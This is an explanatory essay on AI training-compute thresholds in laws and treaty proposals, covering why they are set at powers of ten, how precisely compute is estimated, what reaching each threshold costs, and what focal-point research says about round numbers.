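# Why AI compute thresholds are powers of ten, and how precise they can be

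## What is a compute threshold, and what does a factor of ten mean?

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train an AI model before a legal rule applies to the model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10^25 operations. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked on entering office, set one at 10^26. Both were meant to cover the small group of very large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

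Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A large AI model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, chips run text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. All of this is arithmetic, and the total number of operations is the model's training compute.

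FLOP/s, with a stroke, is a speed, the number of operations a chip or a cluster of chips performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second and so can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, and longer in practice, because no chip runs at top speed throughout a training run. Developers reach 10^25 in months by running thousands of chips at once.

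### Why regulators count operations

Regulators care about what a model can do, and they count operations as a usable stand-in for that. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, falls fairly smoothly as more compute goes into the model. These regularities are known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

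The middle link is especially uneven. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could hardly do arithmetic. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Other abilities have appeared at different amounts of compute in other models, and some researchers think the jumps come from the way the tests are scored.

Regulators use training compute as a crude stand-in for direct tests of a model mostly because it can be roughly known before training starts. A test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model, and by then the developer has already built the thing the regulator was worried about. A large training run ties up thousands of chips for a long time, so developers budget for the compute in advance. Outsiders can also check the amount used, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and an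 inspector can work out the number of operations from those records without seeing the model's design or data. Developers gain little by cutting compute to stay under a threshold, since with the same methods less compute gives a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

Compute thresholds have drawbacks. Some specialised biology models may be dangerous despite using very little compute. Developers can also improve a finished model using little extra compute, and Heim and Koessler estimate that the gains can be equivalent to up to five to twenty times more training compute. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

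### Filters and bans

The AI Act mostly works as such a filter. A developer whose model passes 10^25 must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and deal with any serious risks, but it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If an overcount by a factor of two puts a harmless model above the threshold, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, and the Commission reviews an unnecessary notification. If an undercount keeps a model below the threshold, the Commission misses a notification, though it can still designate the model on other grounds.

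Mistakes are harder to correct when a threshold triggers a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and training below 10^22 is unrestricted. A count that is too high stops a lawful project, and between rival states it may amount to an accusation of cheating. If the count is too low, it lets through a model that the treaty is meant to prevent. This second mistake is hard to undo because, as Scher and colleagues point out, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

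Many proposals combine the two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, describes some with three levels. Models at the lowest level face ordinary requirements, only a joint international laboratory may build models at the middle level, and models at the highest level are prohibited.

The draft treaty's ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, and some models that existed when the treaty was written, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, were already above it. Heim and Koessler say that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, all else equal, which would put a ban above a reporting line. The treaty's case for a lower limit is that all else is not equal, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Measuring a model's compute more precisely would not settle the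 disagreement over where the threshold belongs.

### One factor of ten

10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros, or ten million billion billion. 10^26 has one more zero, so it is ten times as large, although the two look similar on the page. A hundred-kilometre run is longer than a ten-kilometre run by the same factor. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, and the exponent, the small raised number, is the number of tens multiplied together.

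Quantities that range this widely are hard to show on an ordinary axis. If the axis reached 10^26, a model at 10^22 would sit one ten-thousandth of the way along, too close to zero to distinguish from it. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. Dror Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, a chart of the largest known training runs since 2010, is a typical example, with each step up the axis representing a tenfold increase.

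On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, halfway between 10^25 and 10^26 is about 3.2 × 10^25, because multiplying by 3.2 twice gives roughly ten. Doubling a quantity moves it 0.30 of a step, and tripling it moves it 0.48. An estimate that is three times too high would be a serious error in most accounting, but here it is off by slightly less than half a step.

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, according to *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. At that pace, a factor of ten takes about seventeen months. The first model above 10^25 was GPT-4, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. The first model the institute put above 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest training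 run it has been able to estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

The gap between the two thresholds is easier to grasp in dollars. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each one in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He based his estimate on Nvidia's H100, then the company's newest chip, which has a top speed of about 2,000 trillion operations per second in a low-precision number format. He assumed that a well-run project gets 40 per cent of that speed, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost about $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures and "general screwups", which gave $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25.

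Those are 2024 prices, and they depend on the equipment. With the older A100, Clark's figure for 10^26 before the extra half was $119 million instead of $69 million. More recent estimates also vary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a price per operation that gives $10 million for 10^25 and $100 million for 10^26, and notes that full operating costs may add 50 to 100 per cent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same kind of calculation as Clark for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. They assume that developers get 15 to 35 per cent of its top speed and pay $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip. Under those assumptions, 10^25 operations cost between $12 million and $56 million, and 10^26 cost ten times as much. The newest hardware should be cheaper per operation, because Epoch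 AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023.

Reaching 10^25 has no fixed price, but for a given chip and rate, the higher threshold costs ten times as much to reach as the lower one. This mattered to Clark because it affected which companies the rules would cover. He thought that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run, while many companies, some of them European, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more developers than it expected. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above the EU's threshold.

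### A rough size and an exact line

Scientists show how precisely they know a number by how many digits they write. The digits that carry information are called significant figures. "3.8 × 10^25" has two, so a reader can assume the true value is closer to 3.8 × 10^25 than to 3.7 × 10^25 or 3.9 × 10^25. "1 × 10^25" has one, and includes every value that rounds to it, from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. "About 10^25" is less precise still. Most scientists would read it as the nearest power of ten, which on a logarithmic scale means somewhere between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25.

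False precision is stating or treating a figure as more exact than the knowledge behind it. In Clark's working, the cost of 10^26 appears as $69.444 million, which has five significant figures but rests on an assumed price of $2 and an assumed efficiency of 40 per cent. Carrying spare digits through a calculation is harmless, but these inputs support a final answer no more exact than "about $100 million". Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 3.4 × 10^25. The range behind that figure runs from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, nearly an order of magnitude, and 3.4 × 10^25 is near the middle of it on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI marks the entry "low-precision", but anyone who copies the number without that label implies that the second digit is known.

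In a legal text, a power of ten can be an exact limit rather than a rough size. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute "measured in floating point operations is greater than 10^25". The wording has no qualifier such as "roughly", so taken literally, a model trained with exactly 10^25 operations falls outside the presumption, and one more operation brings it in.

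Both readings apply to Inflection-2, a language model from 2023. Epoch AI lists it at 1.0 × 10^25, a figure taken directly from its developer's announcement. Heim and Koessler named it as the only model available in the EU that had officially been reported as crossing the threshold. A scientist would take 1.0 × 10^25 to mean that the model is within a few per cent of the threshold, on either side, but whether the statute's threshold is met depends on which side.

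People who estimate training compute treat 10^25 as a rough size, but those who enforce the threshold have to treat it as an exact boundary. It is not obvious that a number chosen as a rough size can work as an exact boundary.

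## Which AI thresholds are powers of ten, and what reasons were given for them?

Besides the EU's 10^25 and the revoked American 10^26, several other laws, bills and official rules set thresholds for training compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophic harm. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires developers to publish their safety practices. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025, would have required a licence to send the parameters of the largest unpublished models abroad. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added two more thresholds, one to help developers tell whether a model is "general-purpose"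 and one for companies that modify someone else's model.

| Text | Threshold | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Any model | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^23 operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | Computing clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
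| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 operations | General-purpose models presumed to have high-impact capabilities | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | New models | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million | Further training of a covered model | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 operations | Export of unpublished model parameters | Rescission announced May 2025 |
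| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 operations | Sign that a model is general-purpose | In use |
| European Commission guidelines | One third of the original model's training compute | Companies that modify a model | In use |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | New models, counting later modifications | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 operations | New models | Signed December 2025 |

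All of these texts set the threshold for a new model's total compute at an exact power of ten. The executive order's threshold for biological models is exactly three powers of ten lower than its general one.

The five American texts that use 10^26 probably repeat one choice. The executive order had been using the figure for ten months when California's legislators voted on SB 1047, and *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (ABC News, September 2024) describes the bill as relying on the same threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act came later. Only those two state laws survive, and California is still working out how to implement SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

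### Treaty proposals

Treaty drafters have not copied one another's numbers to the same extent, but they also use powers of ten. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI development internationally, four of which set thresholds. Those four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Some of the proposals limit the speed of a computing cluster as well as the total compute that goes into a model.

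| Proposal | Total compute banned | Total compute needing a licence or monitoring | Speed banned | Speed needing a licence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | None given | 16 H100 chips |
| A Narrow Path | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
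| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Twelve of the thirteen thresholds are exact powers of ten. The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, but no two proposals differ by a factor of two or three.

The twelve powers of ten represent fewer than twelve separate decisions, because a speed limit multiplied by a running time gives a limit on total compute. If a drafter chooses powers of ten for the total and the time, the speed will also be a power of ten. In *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running at the banned speed would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the banned total. A cluster running at the lower speed limit would take just as long to reach the lower limit on total compute. In *Keep the Future Human*, the time is 10^7 seconds, or about four months, for both pairs of limits.

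### Figures that are not powers of ten

SB 1047 set a threshold of 3 × 10^25, or 30 per cent of its main threshold, for companies that fine-tuned (further trained) a model the bill already covered. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the result once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The Commission says it made its limit a fraction of the original model's compute because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would treat the two unequally. It expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change the model significantly, but it gives no evidence for choosing a third over a quarter or a half. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure must instead use a third of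 a power of ten, either 10^25 if the model poses systemic risk or 10^23 if it doesn't.

Scher and colleagues also set a lower limit for further training, but at a tenth of their main one, so it is still a power of ten. Three sets of drafters facing much the same problem chose 30 per cent, a third and a tenth. Both 30 per cent and a third are about half an order of magnitude below the main threshold, and that is the finest division used for training compute in any of these texts.

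The other exceptions count hardware. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. They may have chosen 16 because Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips, so the limit equals two servers.

US export controls on chips use a measure called total processing performance, which is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The main limit since 2023 is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The limit is 4 per cent below that. The Diffusion Framework used the same measure to cap most countries' chip imports at 790 million per country over three years. That is the total for 50,000 H100s, which score about 15,800 each.

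All of these exceptions are set relative to something that already exists, whether another threshold, an earlier model or a chip on sale. An official who wants to restrict the A100 can look up its speed and set the limit just below it. To set a threshold for new models the same way, a regulator would need to know the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, and no regulator knows that.

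### How 10^26 became the American figure

The figure of 10^26 FLOP appeared in research before any government used it. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, a widely read paper by Anderljung and colleagues, suggested that regulators could treat any model above some amount of compute as potentially dangerous, "for example 10^26 FLOP". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the EU's negotiations, quotes the passage as an early proposal for an exact threshold, though the paper offered the number as an example. A presidential order used the same number in October 2023.

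The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and set 10^26 as a temporary threshold until then. According to ABC News, people who drafted the American rules called them an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the day from a next generation that might be more powerful.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, gave the clearest defence of the 10^26 threshold. In a letter responding to an attack on the bill by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he wrote that the threshold would exempt from safety testing many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". He added that developers had already tested existing models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the bill would not cover those models. Like the executive order's drafters, he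 regarded the figure as temporary.

Aguirre, who supported the bill, told ABC News that the number of operations was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have" for judging which models might be dangerous. That is a reason to count operations, but it would support a threshold of 10^24 or 10^27 equally well. Wiener's argument requires the threshold to be higher than the compute of any model already tested, so it does limit the choice of number.

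### Many numbers that cover the same models

Wiener's argument rules out low thresholds but leaves a wide choice of higher ones. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a model that was public in September 2024 is about 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thresholds of 6 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would all have exempted every tested model, and none would have covered any model that was public on the day the legislature sent the bill to the governor.

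When a legislator sets a threshold in a gap between existing models, every number in the gap divides those models the same way. Deciding which models the rule should cover therefore doesn't determine the exact figure. A power of ten in the gap is as accurate as any other number there, and easier to write down.

Thresholds within a gap between existing models all cover the same models, but only until developers train new models in that gap. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so it rises from 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 in about four months and reaches 3 × 10^26 about eight months later. A legislator who chooses 10^26 over 6 × 10^25 therefore delays the first covered model by about four months. That matters to a company whose model comes out during those months, but the delay is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

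### The EU's change from 10^26 to 10^25

The AI Act nearly had the same compute threshold as the United States. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a compromise text dated 28 November, presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training compute was greater than 10^26. The draft also included a test of a model's reach, which used another power of ten, 10,000 registered business users in the EU. By the time negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, the compute threshold was 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that they had debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range.

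At a press briefing after the deal, the Commission said the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier (most advanced) models. It called 10^25 an "initial threshold" that it could update. It also said that lawmakers had not discussed whether the figure would apply to any particular model, such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, according to TechCrunch's report *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. It is hard to set a threshold that captures current frontier models without asking which models those are, so perhaps the negotiators relied on a general sense of how large they were.

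Whatever the negotiators' reasons, the change extended coverage to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which the November draft would have left out. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 and that of Gemini Ultra, which Google announced two days before the agreement, at about 5 × 10^25. Any threshold between 7 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 would have covered both models but not PaLM 2, an earlier Google model at about 7 × 10^24. The choice within that range would have affected only one model in Epoch AI's list, Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25.

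The ends of that gap differ by less than a factor of three, and 10^25 is the only power of ten between them. Negotiators who wanted to cover the leading models of 2023 and considered only powers of ten therefore had one option. The Commission's stated aim explains why the exponent is 25 rather than 24 or 26, but not why the threshold is exactly 10^25 rather than, say, 1.5 × 10^25.

### Whether the EU has changed its figure

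A threshold meant to cover the current frontier has to rise over time. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts and that the European Parliament and member states can block. In its Q&A on general-purpose models, the Commission says that it could adjust the value or add further thresholds. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment, so the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

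In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans to update the threshold, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By the following spring, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models might pass the threshold in the coming months, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

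The AI Act's compute threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026. The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in May of that year to address problems in implementing it, such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper from September, lists 10^25 as in force, so the amendment did not replace the threshold. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 18 November, and Uuk's (2026) account of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no proposal to change the number.

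The reason the Commission gave for the EU's threshold no longer applies. In December 2023 the threshold covered a handful of frontier models, but Grok 4 later used about fifty times as much compute as the threshold. Those who want an update have not asked for a more precise number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Erben and colleagues, who recommend regular reviews and a new threshold of 10^26.

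### A cautious guess of 10^24

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the draft treaty's thresholds in much more detail than any government has explained its own.

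The team doesn't think scaling laws can show how much compute a superintelligence would take, partly because the laws assume fixed training methods and data quality, and both are improving quickly. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. The ban would therefore cover even today's leading models, which the team does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. The team acknowledges that the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build a superintelligence.

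Several other considerations favor a higher or lower number. One reason to set the ban lower is that the team expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP when the treaty takes effect could match one trained today with three to nine times as much compute.

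A higher ban threshold would be easier to enforce, because inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 than 1,000 chips working on a run of 10^24. The team gave this little weight, noting that a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that would escape monitoring, would need 730 days to reach 10^24, and that such a long run might attract attention. A low ban threshold also deprives people of useful models that would have been safe. The team wanted the lower threshold of 10^22, where monitoring begins, to be high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident.

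These considerations are reasons to set a threshold higher or lower, but they don't determine the exact number. Someone who accepted all of them could as easily have chosen 5 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. MIRI calls the thresholds its "current best guess", says it isn't tied to them and expects treaty negotiators to consider the matter at much greater length.

### How the Commission worked out 10^23

The only published calculation behind any of these thresholds is in an annex to the Commission's guidelines. It concerns the lowest of the EU's figures, which helps developers decide whether a model is general-purpose, a question they must answer before asking whether it poses systemic risk. The AI Act's definition requires judgement because the model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. The Act's preamble adds that models with at least a billion parameters,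 trained on a large amount of data, should count. The Commission wanted a test that developers could check easily, so it looked for a single amount of compute that would represent both criteria.

It estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters. For six of them, it multiplied the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model learns from) and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. For Model A, this gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^22 operations. For the other two, it multiplied the hours of chip time by half the chip's top speed, because it assumed that the chips ran at half speed.

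| Model | Parameters | Training data or chip time | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | 10^23 |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
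| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

From these eight numbers, the Commission concluded that 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. It did not calculate an average. For numbers spread this widely, the natural average is the geometric mean, which is the eighth root of their product and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. It comes to about 1.8 × 10^23, which is a quarter of the way from 10^23 to 10^24 on that scale, so 10^23 is a fair summary of the sample's rough size.

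The sample is also imprecise because "roughly a billion" parameters covers models with 0.6 billion to 3.8 billion, and the amount of training data varies even more. A text model with exactly one billion parameters reaches 10^23 only after training on about 17 trillion tokens. With the 3.3 trillion tokens that Model A had, it would reach 2 × 10^22. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what counts as a large amount of data, which the Act doesn't define.

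As an exact boundary, 10^23 has awkward results even among the eight models. The criterion applies to models with more than 10^23 FLOP. Model A falls below it, although it has the most parameters of the eight, nearly four times the number in the preamble. Model B does not meet the criterion at the 10^23 listed in the annex, but it does at the Commission's unrounded result of 1.08 × 10^23. If the Commission had assumed that the chips achieved 45 per cent of their top speed instead of 50, the result would have been 0.97 × 10^23, and Model B would not have met the criterion.

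These eight models also have no clear gap in compute where a threshold could be set, so its exact value matters. Using Model B's unrounded figure, a threshold of 10^23 covers seven of them, but 2 × 10^23 would cover only two, because the other five fall between the two figures. If the Commission wanted to include typical small commercial models, it was right to go below the average, since a threshold at the average would leave out about half of them. But a threshold of 7 × 10^22 would have included all eight, and the guidelines don't include a reason for preferring 10^23.

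The Commission made the criterion only a guide. A model above 10^23 that does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose, and a model below it can qualify in exceptional cases if it is versatile enough.

The choice of models affected the threshold far more than any rounding. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, records that the draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's earlier sample included several models below 10^23 FLOP that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. The Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act was meant for, removed them and raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. The choice of average makes little difference by comparison, since the median of the remaining eight models is about 1.6 × 10^23 and the ordinary mean is 2.3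 × 10^23.

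## Why do people settle on round numbers?

The Commission could have defended several figures near 10^23 for its general-purpose threshold, but it chose the power of ten. Other drafters also chose powers of ten, with less evidence, and no study has tested why. Economists, linguists and psychologists have studied round numbers in bargaining, conversation, exams and sport. Their findings suggest several explanations, but applying them to AI thresholds is an inference.

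### Guessing what others will choose

One explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a book on bargaining first published in 1960. Schelling asked an informal sample of people to solve puzzles in which they won a prize only if they matched others' answers without talking to them. When they had to pick heads or tails, 36 of 42 picked heads. When they had to meet someone in New York without arranging a place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither heads nor noon is better in itself than the alternatives. Each person looks for the answer that the others will expect everyone to notice. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

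In one of the puzzles, Schelling asked 41 people to name an amount of money, which they could have if they all named the same amount. Thirty-eight of them named a power of ten, but they disagreed on which one, and only 12 chose the most popular answer, $1,000,000.

A conspicuous option is less useful for reaching agreement when there are others like it. One of Schelling's maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads chose four different ones. The EU's negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a range that includes six powers of ten. A power of ten stands out like the single house only after something else has narrowed the range to less than a factor of ten. In 2023, the wish to cover GPT-4 but not much smaller models did this.

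Schelling thought that round numbers attract people even when they can talk to one another, as legislators can, and don't have to guess what the others will choose. He wrote that a car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price is $2,507.63 "is fairly pleading to be relieved of $7.63". When governments shared out the cost of UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1 per cent of each country's gross national product.

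Schelling reasoned that each side in a negotiation would usually give up a little more rather than lose the deal, and that each knows this about the other. Bargaining ends when they reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. A figure that differs only slightly from those around it gives neither side a reason to stop there. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold at 50, Schelling wrote, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will assume that he "has hit the skids".

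Suppose developers persuaded the Commission to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25. A company with a model at 1.6 × 10^25 would ask for a little more, and the Commission would have no better reason to stop at 1.5 than at 1.7. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be a far bigger concession, but everyone would recognize 10^26 as a natural stopping point. If Schelling is right, thresholds should change rarely and by whole factors of ten.

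Schelling's most convincing examples, however, involve differences in kind. Both sides in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas, and he doubted that they could have settled on a rule allowing some gas, because such a rule would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations differs from one trained with 10^25 only in degree. The thirty-eighth parallel, which Schelling considered a powerful focus for the stalemate in the Korean War, is a closer comparison. Thirty-eight is not a round number, but the line was conspicuous because it had already divided the country before the war. An odd threshold such as 1.7 × 10^25 might likewise become hard to change after some years in force. If so, roundness would matter mainly when legislators first choose a figure.

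### How strong the effect is

Economists have since run controlled versions of Schelling's puzzles, starting with *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994). A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta et al., 1994), used games in which the possible agreements differed only in their labels, so a player's only reason to prefer one label was a better chance of matching the other player. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a review of this research, reports that many later experiments have confirmed Schelling's early results. People find focal points easily when everyone gains equally from agreeing.

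People match each other's choices much less often when their interests differ even slightly. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich had pairs of players choose X or Y and paid them only if their choices matched. When every match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time. The experimenters then paid one player slightly more for matching on X and the other slightly more for matching on Y. With payments of $5.10 and $5, the share choosing X fell to 52 per cent and the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent that players would expect from tossing coins. When the larger payment was $6 or $10, the expected rates were 46 and 47 per cent.

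Focal points mattered more in other experiments. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments in which two players, each with a base on a grid, claimed discs worth money and earned nothing if both claimed the same disc. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the one nearer their base. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, 66 per cent of players on one side did so and 52 per cent on the other. In a later version, players could see each other's claims and had 90 seconds to revise their own. They first made sure that all the money was claimed, then tried to divide it as equally as possible. Closeness to a base affected only the choice between divisions that were equally good on both counts. This suggests that focal points matter less in open negotiation than Schelling believed.

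House sales give his view some support. Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015), in *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, found sharp spikes in negotiated American house prices at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000, which neither convenience nor the sellers' asking prices could easily explain. Buyers and sellers have opposed interests, but they can talk at length. Talking may bring their offers close together and let a round number settle the small remaining difference. The players who chose X or Y could not talk, and even ten cents was enough to make them choose differently.

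The EU's negotiations may have worked the same way. The parties had reasons to disagree over 10^25 and 10^26, because the choice decided whether the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra would have to comply. Both figures are powers of ten, so roundness couldn't settle the matter. Once the parties had chosen the exponent, hardly anyone stood to gain from 1.2 × 10^25 rather than 10^25. In experiments, focal points are most effective when people have no stake in which option they agree on, so even a slight preference for 1.2 × 10^25 could have made the parties less likely to settle on the round number.

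### Notation and the number of fingers

Even a drafter working alone, with nobody to coordinate with, has reason to choose a power of ten. In scientific notation, it requires choosing only the exponent. Writing 1.7 × 10^25 also requires choosing the 1.7, which the drafter may then have to explain. Researchers' charts also have a gridline at each power of ten, so a discussion that starts from such a chart easily becomes a choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

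Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* describes how people choose between coarse and fine scales in ordinary speech. Someone who says "forty-five minutes" probably means it less exactly than someone who says "forty minutes", because forty-five is on the quarter-hour scale and forty is only on the finer scale of five-minute steps. Krifka adds that the simplest way to refine a scale is to halve each step, which is why multiples of five are the next roundest numbers after multiples of ten.

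Krifka was not writing about compute, but the idea fits the limits for modified models. California's 30 per cent and the Commission's one third are both about half a power of ten down on a logarithmic scale. A drafter who wanted a scale one level finer than whole powers of ten would choose figures like these.

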